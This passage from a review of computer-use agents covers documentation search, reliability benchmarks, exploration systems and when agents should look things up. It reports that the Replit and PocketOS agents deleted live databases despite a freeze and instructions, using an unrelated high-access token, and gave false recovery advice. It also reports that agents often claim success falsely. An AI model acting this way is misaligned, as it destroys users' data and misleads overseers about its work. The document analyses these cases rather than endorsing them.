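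| OS-Symphony, GPT-5 mini, OSWorld (text search) | 50 | 53.78% | 54.81% | 1.03 |
| OS-Symphony, GPT-5 mini, OSWorld (browser) | 50 | 53.78% | 58.05% | 4.27 |
| VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 50 | 62.54% | 63.14% | 0.60 |
| VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 100 | 65.82% | 68.77% | 2.95 |
| VLAA-GUI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 50 | 68.92% | 71.11% | 2.19 |
| VLAA-GUI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 100 | 70.04% | 71.67% | 1.63 |
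| VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 50 | 49.4% | 60.4% | 11.0 |
| VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 100 | 53.9% | 61.0% | 7.1 |

In OS-Symphony, GPT-5 mini both searches and performs the task, so the gain can't come from a stronger model's advice. The gain of 4.27 points, or about 15 tasks, appeared only when the searcher could see the pages. Yang and colleagues argue that text alone loses the visual cues in tutorials full of screenshots. The gain was largest in everyday programs such as browsers and email, where success rose from 50.65% to 61.86%. On tasks involving several programs, success fell slightly, from 48.06% to 47.37%, and with text search it fell to 39.30%. In GUIDE, YouTube tutorials also didn't help with such tasks, perhaps because few tutorials cover the same combination of programs.

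Chance may account for part of these differences. Yang and colleagues report that the same agent often solves a task in one run and fails it in the next. When they counted a task as solved if any of five runs succeeded, the success rate was 79.40%, compared with 65.84% for their best agent in a single run.

The larger gains on WindowsAgentArena equal about 17 tasks with 50 steps and 11 with 100. But Gemini 3 Flash got its tutorials from a more capable Gemini model, so part of the improvement may come from that model's own knowledge, as with the planner in MAGE. Removing VLAA-GUI's other two components also lowered scores more on Windows than on OSWorld, so the agent may have needed more help in general there. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gains of about 2 points are probably a better guide to what search adds for a strong model on familiar software.

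In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a search helped an agent find what it had missed. The task, which also appears in the tutorial study, was to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. The agent changed the color on one master slide, the template that controls the others, and declared the task finished. A separate checker rejected this because the number was still gray. The agent then searched and found a tutorial that advised repeating the change on every master slide, which led it to a second one it had overlooked. If the checker had accepted the first attempt, the agent wouldn't have searched, because it didn't know that anything was missing. Even with the checker, 91.9% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at the 100-step limit ended with a false claim of success.

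Newer agents have search built in. In a demonstration from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), the agent has to find a popular social media post about the World Cup knockout match with the largest comeback. It searches the web to identify the match before opening the app. The agent looks up a fact about football rather than how to use the app. Showing how much built-in search helps with rare functions would require a comparison with search turned off.

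### Knowing what to search for

Agents often need to know the right words already to find the right page. In *LongDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of search without the open web. They collected data and official documentation from 17 US national surveys, with the documentation averaging 263,000 tokens per question. Agents had to answer 505 questions by finding the relevant variables in the documentation and writing code to calculate the results. The agents could read chosen pages, search for exact keywords or use a ranked search.

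GPT-5 answered 69% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 53% and the other models between 12% and 48%. GPT-5 also took far fewer steps, averaging 5.5 for each group of questions, compared with 66.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to prior knowledge. GPT-5 seemed to know how surveys usually abbreviate variables, so it could guess useful search terms before reading anything. It also combined several keyword searches in one step.

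Better programming may account for some of GPT-5's advantage, since a model that finds the right variable can still calculate the wrong result. The scoring is also lenient for small numbers. An answer passes if it is within 5% of the true value or within 1 of it, so any answer from 2 to 4 counts as correct when the true value is 3.

The finding about search terms plausibly applies to software too. A model that half remembers PyCharm's "Store as project file" option can search for it by name, even if the user's request doesn't mention it. Retrieval may therefore help least with functions the model knows nothing about, even though those are the ones it most needs to look up. Testing this would require comparing how well models search for functions they know to different degrees, but LongDA doesn't separate search ability from prior knowledge.

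In 2026, Long and colleagues introduced WebOne, a dataset for testing agents on unfamiliar websites. According to Nguyen and colleagues, agents have to search the open web for documentation before attempting a task, and they find general documentation instead of a tutorial for that task. In this respect, WebOne is more like DocOS than the tests that supply tutorials.

### Outdated pages and changing interfaces

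A successful search can still return instructions for the wrong version. DocOS runs each application from a stored copy, while the expected pages for Blender are in the "latest" edition of its manual, which changes with each release. Unless the maintainers update both together, even the official page will eventually describe a newer version than the one the agent is using. Tutorials can also be too old. The unofficial page on the Hook modifier was for Blender 3.1, and an agent can't tell from an old page's steps which of them still apply.

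Updates can also change how an agent has to search. In *TimeWarp* (2026), Ishmam and Marino tested web agents on successive versions of the same websites. An early version of the encyclopedia site has long pages without a table of contents, and its search box finds only exact matches. Later versions add a table of contents and suggest pages as the user types, which should make the right section easier to find. But newer designs also add obstacles. On one version of the news site, the agent has to recognize and click a search icon before it can type a query, and pop-up ads can get in the way. Nguyen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents do worse when interfaces change. Documentation sites change in the same ways, so an agent may have trouble finding a page even if its content is still accurate.

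Web pages can also contain hostile instructions, which an agent may follow as if they came from its user.

Search is still one of the few remedies when a model's knowledge is out of date. In one OS-Symphony run, the agent got stuck because the installed version of Chrome differed from the one it had learned about. The searcher found a suitable tutorial, and the agent finished the task. The searcher could compare the pages it found with a screenshot of the installed version, which helped. A plain text query doesn't identify the installed version unless the agent includes the version number.

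## Trial and error without instructions: measured costs and reported accidents

An agent that doesn't search, or searches and finds nothing useful, has to work out the steps by trying them. Simple arithmetic suggests that this can go surprisingly well if the agent notices its mistakes and can undo them, but badly otherwise.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before. An agent that can't recover from mistakes then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

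$$p^n$$

A small improvement in the success rate of each step lets an agent complete many more long tasks. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the agent completes 60% of 10-step tasks but only 36% of 20-step tasks. At 99% per step, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks.

Most agents can recover from some of their mistakes. Suppose the agent notices and undoes a failed step with probability $r$, then tries again as often as necessary. A mistake that it undoes costs only time, so the step eventually succeeds with probability

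$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

If the agent undoes 80% of its mistakes, its success rate rises from 95% to 99% per step and from 36% to 81% over a 20-step task.

Recovery helps even more when the agent doesn't know a step. Suppose a function could be in any of five menus, so the first guess is right 20% of the time. An agent that undoes 95% of its wrong guesses and never tries the same menu twice will find the function about 90% of the time. Real agents don't always meet these conditions. The original agent in MAGE kept repeating the same clicks. An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can undo it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in VLAA-GUI usually claimed success when it had failed.

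If the wrong choices are irreversible, the agent gets only one guess, and its chance of being right falls back to 20%. A wrong guess may also do lasting damage. An agent that gets an irreversible step right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 100 tasks. Retrying failed tasks can raise the share it completes, but each new attempt at the irreversible step risks damage again.

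### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The formula $p^n$ treats all mistakes as independent, but in practice agents solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Researchers measure this by running each task several times. Pass@k is the probability of succeeding in at least one of $k$ runs, and pass^k is the probability of succeeding in all of them. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

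$$\binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For example, a task that an agent solves in two of three runs contributes 2/3 to pass^1 and nothing to pass^3.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran OSWorld tasks repeatedly in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. Agent S3, a harness running GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so it solved roughly 42% in some runs and not in others. The researchers also ran three models three times each. The last column of the table shows the calculated rate at which each model would succeed three times in a row if every task were equally hard for it.

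| Model | Average success | Success in all three runs | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three models were much more consistent than they would be if success on every task were a matter of luck. The gap between average and repeated success was smallest for the strongest model, but 9 points is still a large drop for someone who needs the same job done every day.

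Some of the variation comes from randomness in how a model picks its words. Removing that randomness raised the rate of success in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. None of the three models became fully repeatable. Small differences in the software matter too. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer between runs, Claude's rate of success in all three fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

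They also tested trial and error directly by letting agents retry a failed task up to five times. Plain retries raised GPT-5's average success from 57.6% to 64.5%, Claude's from 70.2% to 73.2% and Kimi's from 50.8% to 62.3%. When a simulated user also explained how the result differed from the expected one, the three models reached 73.0%, 77.4% and 72.7% respectively. Retrying evidently helps more when the agent learns what went wrong. Ordinary software often gives no such explanation, and the simulated user could draw on the benchmark's own evaluation.

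Clearer task descriptions made some retries unnecessary. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what the checking scripts required, without explaining the steps. GPT-5 then averaged 68.1% and Claude 73.1% without any retries, which roughly matched or beat plain retries with the original wording. Kimi gained less, reaching 55.5%. Some apparent failures of trial and error on OSWorld may therefore be due to vague requests.

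Experience from earlier runs helped some models and not others. After two rounds of turning past runs into a written plan, GPT-5's rate of success in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then recovered to 66.2%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that, because Claude tends to solve tasks with code, it made changes that their system for reviewing runs had trouble detecting. That system also had access to which runs had succeeded, which an agent working alone would have to judge for itself.

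Consistency seems to be improving more slowly than average success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They found only small improvements in reliability over that time. For each task, they scored consistency as

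$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36.

But an agent that fails all five runs also scores 1. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore scores lower on consistency. That may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models also vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task.

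Newer models' results still vary by type of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in either all three attempts or none at each task in the "stop" group. In the 18-task "divert" group, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts.

Repeating an identical task is also easier than handling variations of it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on ten versions of each type of task in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage internal requests. One kind of agent, tested with four models, succeeded on at least one version of 33% to 55% of task types but didn't succeed on all ten versions of any type. Success on all ten versions probably matters more to a company, since its staff rarely need exactly the same request processed twice.

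### Speed and success in unfamiliar programs

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *OSExpert-Eval*, a benchmark of 113 tasks released in March, and tests five agents on it. The tasks are harder and less familiar than those in OSWorld. Thirty combine several functions of GIMP or LibreOffice, and 33 require precise actions such as tracing the outline of an object. The other 50 use programs that the agents had probably seldom or never seen. Twenty of these are in Tableau, a tool for charting data, and 30 are in MiniWord, a text editor that the researchers built with an unusual layout.

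Agents had up to 30 steps per task. A human expert needs fewer than 10 for most of the tasks and 14 for the longest. The table shows the highest average success rate among the five agents and average times in seconds.

| Task group | Best success | Human expert | Qwen3-VL-8B | Agent S3 with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP, several functions | 6% | 18 | 139 | 998 |
| LibreOffice, several functions | 8% | 25 | 136 | 1,231 |
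| Tableau | 5% | 16 | 135 | 623 |
| MiniWord | 6% | 48 | 153 | 628 |
| GIMP, precise actions | 7% | 22 | 83 | 702 |
| LibreOffice, precise actions | 10% | 11 | 138 | 633 |

The agents succeeded on 0% to 10% of tasks in every group. The researchers report that the agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as an expert, although individual ratios in their results range from about 3 to 71. The human experts had practiced the tasks beforehand, so a person using the program for the first time would be much slower than they were. The times include failed attempts, and since the agents nearly always failed, the figures mostly measure how long an agent keeps trying before it stops or runs out of steps.

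All five agents date from 2025, and GPT-5 came out in August of that year. Newer models have since done much better on OSWorld, so current agents would probably also score higher on OSExpert-Eval than these five did.

Extra steps probably account for only a small part of the delay. *OSWorld-Human*, a 2025 study by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang cited by Liu and colleagues, found that agents took about 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people on OSWorld. If an agent took 2.7 times as many steps as a person and 50 times as long, each step would take more than 18 times as long. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that slow thinking causes more of the delay than wrong clicks do. In the OSWorld study, planning at every step took nearly half of the total time.

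### How OSExpert explores a program

The researchers argue that agents are slow and unreliable because they work out each procedure again for every task. Their system, OSExpert, explores a program before users give it tasks and saves what it learns. It doesn't read a manual, whereas ScienceCUA used practice only to refine notes from one.

OSExpert explores by depth-first search, which follows one path through a program to its end before starting on the next. A model prepares a sample file, looks at the opening screen, lists the menus and buttons worth exploring, and puts them on a stack. The system then repeats the following steps:

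1. It takes the most recent item off the stack, restarts the program and replays the recorded actions that lead to that point.
2. It tries the next planned action, such as opening a submenu.
3. If this reveals further options, it adds them to the stack.
4. If it completes a function, such as changing an image's contrast, the system saves the plan and the actions as a skill, with a note on when to use it.
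5. If the action fails, a model suggests a correction and the system tries again, up to four times. After that, it records the function as one it couldn't learn.

A breadth-first search would open every top-level menu before going deeper. It could eventually find the same functions, but much of its early effort would go into opening menus without completing anything. Depth-first search yields usable skills sooner, which matters if exploration has to stop early.

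OSExpert then combines the saved functions into longer procedures and trains a small language model to write a complete plan for a user's request in one go. The agent follows this plan, checking the screen before each action. If the plan fails, the agent goes back to working step by step, with relevant skills in its input.

The next table compares Qwen3-VL-8B alone with OSExpert using the same model for both exploration and the tasks. Early stopping means the agent gives up immediately if a request depends on a function it failed to learn.

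| Task group | Qwen3-VL-8B alone | OSExpert | Time without early stopping | Time with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP, several functions | 0% | 33% | 84 s | 32 s |
| LibreOffice, several functions | 0% | 29% | 91 s | 29 s |
| Tableau | 0% | 25% | 75 s | 28 s |
| MiniWord | 0% | 37% | 84 s | 41 s |
| GIMP, precise actions | 7% | 28% | 61 s | 35 s |
| LibreOffice, precise actions | 10% | 26% | 82 s | 39 s |

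Success rose to between 25% and 37% in every group, or about 34 tasks instead of 3 over the whole benchmark. A stronger model's advice can't explain the improvement, and having GPT-5 direct the exploration made almost no difference. The saved skills seem more useful than those that agents wrote from memory in SkillsBench, probably because OSExpert had tried each procedure in the program before saving it.

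Exploration accounts for only part of the gain. For GIMP and LibreOffice, the researchers explored only the parts of each program most relevant to the test tasks, and a user's request could easily involve a menu they had left out. They also gave the system prepared techniques for precise actions, such as using a separate program to find an object's outline and clicking along it. Without these techniques, success on the precise tasks was 14% in GIMP and 10% in LibreOffice, so much of the gain on those tasks came from human help.

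MiniWord provides the best evidence for exploration. OSExpert explored the whole program and completed 30% of the tasks even without the prepared techniques. The model couldn't have learned MiniWord's layout in training, and the agent had no manual to consult. An agent using a company's private invoicing program may be in much the same position. MiniWord is a small program, though, and the same researchers designed it, the tasks and the agent.

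Exploration added little for familiar software. On OSWorld's tasks for GIMP and three LibreOffice programs, OSExpert raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate by zero to four percentage points per program, a total of three more tasks out of 143. The OSExpert paper says that, with so few retries, the models could hardly get beyond what they already knew, and that the gains came mainly from making fewer errors over several steps. This supports the earlier YouTube study's objection that an agent's own ability limits what it can discover. It also fits poorly with the OSExpert paper's explanation of its OSExpert-Eval results, which credits most of the improvement on longer tasks and unfamiliar programs to new knowledge of procedures.

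### The cost of exploring and the value of stopping

If a program has $N$ functions and reaching each one takes $M$ steps on average, the cost of exploring it grows roughly with $M \times N$. A full exploration of MiniWord covered 415 states, while partial explorations of GIMP and LibreOffice Writer covered 721 and 210. With GPT-5, exploring one program cost about $20 to $50, and fully exploring a large program could cost much more.

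An explorer is most likely to miss rarely used functions. The researchers acknowledge that a limited search may not reach functions that are deeply nested or seldom used. Someone who already knows which function matters could direct the search toward it, but a system exploring in advance doesn't know what users will request. Using a manual takes less searching because its author has already found the functions.

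Early stopping saved more time than anything else. It cut the average on longer LibreOffice tasks from 91 seconds to 29, while the fast planner typically saved around 10 seconds or less. Liu and colleagues say that OSExpert closes about 80% of the speed gap between agents and experts, but that figure includes tasks the agent gave up on. An agent that refused every request would have an even lower average time. Stopping early is still valuable, because a person who learns after half a minute that the agent can't help loses much less time than one who waits 20 minutes.

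Early stopping may make the agent give up on something it could have done. A recorded failure might have come from a poor attempt during exploration, an unexpected pop-up or a misread screen. The researchers measured the time saved by early stopping but don't report success rates without it, so their results don't show how many solvable tasks the agent abandoned.

Exploration can also supplement written instructions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls engineering software, including ParaView, a program for displaying scientific data. The system stores knowledge from manuals, tutorials and its own exploration of software in a graph of linked information. Retrieval from this graph, combined with model components adapted to particular roles, raised success in controlling ParaView from 55% to 75%. Exploration may have contributed, but much of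 the gain could have come from the manuals, tutorials or adapted components.

### Practice copies and live systems

OSExpert can experiment freely because it restarts the program before following each new path. This brings $r$ in the earlier formula close to 1 for mistakes within the program. Nguyen and colleagues similarly copied OSWorld's virtual machine to preview an action. A wrong click in such a copy uses time and processing but doesn't delete anyone's work.

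On a live system, looking around is usually safe, since opening a menu rarely changes anything. Finding out what a command does is riskier because it often means running the command. For example, an agent exploring Slack could learn how to post to a channel by posting a message that everyone in the channel might see, and restarting Slack wouldn't remove it.

Copies may lack the real accounts, data and connected services that a task depends on, and the provider of an online service may not offer a copy at all. An agent may also learn a procedure that works only in the copy. Claude's consistency dropped after purely cosmetic changes, which suggests that small differences can matter.

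When no good copy is available, an undo function can partly replace it. Trying a delete command is much safer if the software moves files to the trash than if it erases them immediately. Another option is to check each action before it takes effect. In GURU, a separate set of rules blocks any consequential action that exceeds fixed limits. These rules protect against hazards their writers anticipated, but they may not catch an unfamiliar command whose side effects nobody considered.

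A copy also protects the live system only if the agent can't reach that system from inside the copy. This separation failed in two widely reported accidents.

### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones.

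The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, wouldn't work in this case. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Masad said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents and that Replit would force it to search them. If this second-hand report is accurate, the lack of access could explain the wrong advice about recovery, but it less naturally explains why the agent ignored the freeze.

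The second accident happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says that Cursor, a coding program running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a separate setup for testing) when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume, so both were deleted.

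Railway's own account supports the main facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token gave the widest access Railway offers and that the deletion took effect immediately and couldn't be undone. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says Railway gave no warning that the token could do more. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits Railway hadn't made the choice clear.

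*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive confirmed restoring the data within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane. Railway had separate disaster backups that didn't appear in the customer's account. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

### Causes, frequency and the agent's own account

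The PocketOS case seems to support reading documentation. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered in part, "I didn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments". Crane reported that, according to that documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so an agent that had read it might have stopped.

The agent might also have continued. It had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked, though the rule it quoted was about Git, a program for tracking versions of code, and the deletion wasn't a Git command. An agent that doesn't extend such a rule to deleting a database may not draw the right conclusion from a help page either. In the Replit case, the agent made changes despite a direct instruction not to. A token with narrower access would have prevented the PocketOS deletion whether or not the agent had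 read anything, and the delay that Railway later introduced would have made it reversible.

These reports show that such accidents can happen with capable models and paying customers, but they give almost no information about how often. Estimating a rate would require counting the sessions in which agents had similar access and nothing went wrong. Two accidents would be alarming in a thousand sessions, but in a billion they would be a lower rate than most people achieve. The cases that reach the news are also unusual. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, but someone who loses an afternoon's work to an agent may never mention it, and other companies may not disclose worse accidents.

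The causes are also uncertain, because each report describes a single run and agents can behave differently when given the same task again. Lemkin didn't publish the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack notes, so outsiders can't reconstruct the Replit run. Nobody has reported repeating either session with documentation, a different model or clearer instructions.

Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. When a model is asked afterward to explain what it did, it writes new text. It can draw on the record of its actions, but that record may not contain the reason for its choice. The question can also shape the answer. A model that is told it has destroyed a company's data may well apologize and list broken rules, because people usually respond to such an accusation that way. Grosvenor and colleagues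 cite a related complaint by Graepel, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, that an account of how a system reached a conclusion should give the actual steps, not a story composed afterward.

The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check by trying it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent also said that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Nobody can check that statement in the same way, and the agent's error about a plain feature of its own platform is a reason to doubt its account of its motives.

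Parts of such an explanation can still be useful. Cursor's records could show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. Whether reading it would have changed the outcome is a separate question, because an agent leaves many pages unread before any action, and most of them would make no difference. Answering it would require recreating the situation in a copy and running the agent many times, with and without the relevant page in its input.

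## Tests of the decision to look something up

An agent can't read every page that might matter before every action, so it has to judge which lookups are worth the time. Researchers have mostly studied this choice with models that answer questions, because the same question is easy to run with and without a search. Software tasks differ from question answering in ways that change some of the findings.

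### A rule for one action

Suppose an agent would complete a task unaided with probability $p$. A lookup would turn a failure into a success with probability $g$, and a success into a failure with probability $m$, for example because the page describes another version. The agent should look something up when

$$(1-p)\,g\,V + (h_0 - h_1)\,H > C + p\,m\,V$$

Here $V$ is the value of success and $C$ is the loss from searching, including the delay. The chance of doing damage is $h_0$ without the lookup and $h_1$ with it, and $H$ is the loss the damage would cause. The left side adds the expected gain in success to the harm avoided. The right side adds the loss from searching to the risk of being misled.

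The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In all three cases, success is worth $1, a search costs $0.05, and a lookup turns 50% of failures into successes and 5% of successes into failures.

| | Making text bold | Finding an obscure chart setting | Deleting an unfamiliar storage volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Common, reversible | Rare, reversible | Rare, irreversible |
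| Unaided success | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of $1,000 damage without a lookup | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Chance of $1,000 damage with a lookup | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Expected benefit of a lookup | $0.01 | $0.25 | $30.25 |
| Expected cost of a lookup | $0.10 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Look it up? | No | Yes | Yes |

With these values and no risk of damage, a lookup is worthwhile whenever the agent's chance of succeeding without one, including on retries, is below about 82%. If the agent could undo wrong clicks and find the chart setting 90% of the time, it would do better to keep trying, unless the wrong clicks took longer than the search.

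For the deletion, the possible damage outweighs everything else. Even if the agent were 98% sure to succeed, a lookup would be worth its cost if it prevented one $1,000 accident in about 11,000 tasks. But the rule only compares acting after a lookup with acting without one. A 2% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $20 on a task worth $1, so this agent should make a backup or ask someone before deleting anything, regardless of what it finds on the page.

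But an agent doesn't know these probabilities. Popularity thresholds and the confidence check in CloudAPIBench roughly estimate $p$, but not how much the lookup would help.

### Running each question with and without search

To find out whether searching was worthwhile, Kim (2026), in *When Should LLMs Search?*, had a model answer each question once from memory and once after a forced search. Kim labeled a question "no search" if the model succeeded from memory, "search" if it succeeded only with the search, and "unsolved" if it failed both ways.

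Kim gives one example in which a search can help and another in which it can hurt. A model asked for the occupation of Lothrop Stoddard, a little-known writer and journalist, may answer wrongly from memory but correctly after a search. Asked for the capital of Georgia, a model working from memory may identify both the country and the US state as possible meanings, but after a search it may simply answer Tbilisi or Atlanta.

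Kim trained two small models on the labels, first by having them imitate good choices and then with preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. To score a model's choices, Kim used macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "search" choices that were right, say) with recall (the share of questions needing a search on which it chose to search):

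$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a model can't score well by always searching. Training raised it from 0.708 to 0.824 for Google's Gemma E2B and from 0.705 to 0.837 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Gemma mainly learned to avoid needless searches, while Qwen also missed fewer useful ones. The models evidently learned which questions to search on, since searching more often or less often overall wouldn't produce both changes.

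These scores measure agreement with the labels, not the share of questions answered correctly, and they cover only questions for which the paired runs show which choice was right. In software, the "unsolved" group could be very large. Most DocOS tasks would belong to it, because the agents failed both with and without the right page. In such cases, it is often best to stop, as OSExpert does when it recognizes a function it failed to learn.

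The labels are also specific to one model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* that a weak model may need a tool for a problem that a strong one can solve alone. A label made for last year's model may therefore call for a search that this year's model doesn't need.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison on seven models. In one test, the models described 500 subjects taken from real chat logs. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for four of the models, with the share of questions on which each searched in parentheses.

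| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was deciding question by question. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and gained nothing from it. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the inadequate answers and worsened 32% of the good ones. If each improvement helped as much as each worsening hurt, searching would help on balance only when the chance of a good unaided answer was below about 58%, even if it took no time or compute.

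The last column probably makes the models' choices look worse than they were. It counts the better of two runs for each question, which will usually give a higher score than either run alone, even if searching has no effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without a search. At least one of its two runs will be right 96% of the time, but no rule for when to search could raise its score above 80%. This matters most for GPT-5.5, the only model run with randomness in its choice of words. Labels based on a single pair of runs have the same weakness.

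Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it needed help. For the six open models, the classifiers were generally more accurate than asking the model. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, and the classifiers didn't do it reliably. The need for help depends only on the model and the task, but the benefit of a search also depends on what it returns. In the rule's terms, $p$ is easier to estimate than $g$ or $m$.

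### Over-searching and under-searching

An agent over-searches when it looks things up even though this can't help, and under-searches when it doesn't look up something that would help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studies over-searching with 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. Some of these ask about the future, such as who will be US president in 2075. Others assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, like the Georgia question. The correct response is to abstain, which includes pointing out the problem or asking what the user meant.

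Nine models answered questions with no search and then with up to ten searches per question. Searching raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 with 3 billion parameters, whose score fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost an average of 2.5 points on abstention and gained 12.6 on answerable questions.

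The evidence of wasted effort is stronger. Xie and colleagues measured the cost of each correct response as

$$\frac{\text{tokens written} + 0.25 \times \text{tokens read} + 500 \times \text{searches}}{\text{correct responses}}$$

where a correct response can be an answer or an abstention. The average cost doubled from 382 to 765 when models could search. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped improving on answerable questions after about seven searches, but its costs kept rising up to the limit of 19. (On another set of questions, Zhang (2026) also found diminishing gains from allowing more rounds of search.) Setting o4-mini to reason harder nearly tripled the cost and left overall accuracy at about 60%. Bad search results made matters worse. When the models searched a noisy collection of web text instead of current Wikipedia, the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high, because they kept looking.

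Requests that a program can't fulfill, such as the infeasible ones in OSWorld, are the software equivalent of unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the retrieved text included direct evidence against an answer. Manuals seldom list what a program can't do, so an agent looking for a missing function may find many related pages but none stating that the function doesn't exist.

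Under-searching is harder to measure than unnecessary searching. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured unnecessary searching in two 7-billion-parameter models, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on questions that require several facts. The study split each answer into steps and, for every step with a search, asked the model to answer that part from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its searches and R1-Searcher 20.2%.

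In steps without a search, the model's information was wrong 34% of the time for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher. The researchers treat these figures as rates of under-searching, but a model can also go wrong by misreading a document or drawing a bad inference, and a search might not have helped. To show that the model should have searched, they would need to rerun the same step with a search, as Kim did for whole questions. The over-searching figures are better supported because the researchers did test the alternative by having the model answer from memory, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

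### Confidence triggers and search penalties

The simplest remedy is a confidence trigger, which starts a search when the model gives a low probability to the words it is about to write. This works only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts whether it is correct. A model that learned a menu's old location may give it a high probability, so no search would start. A model may also give several correct phrasings a low probability each, which would start an unnecessary search.

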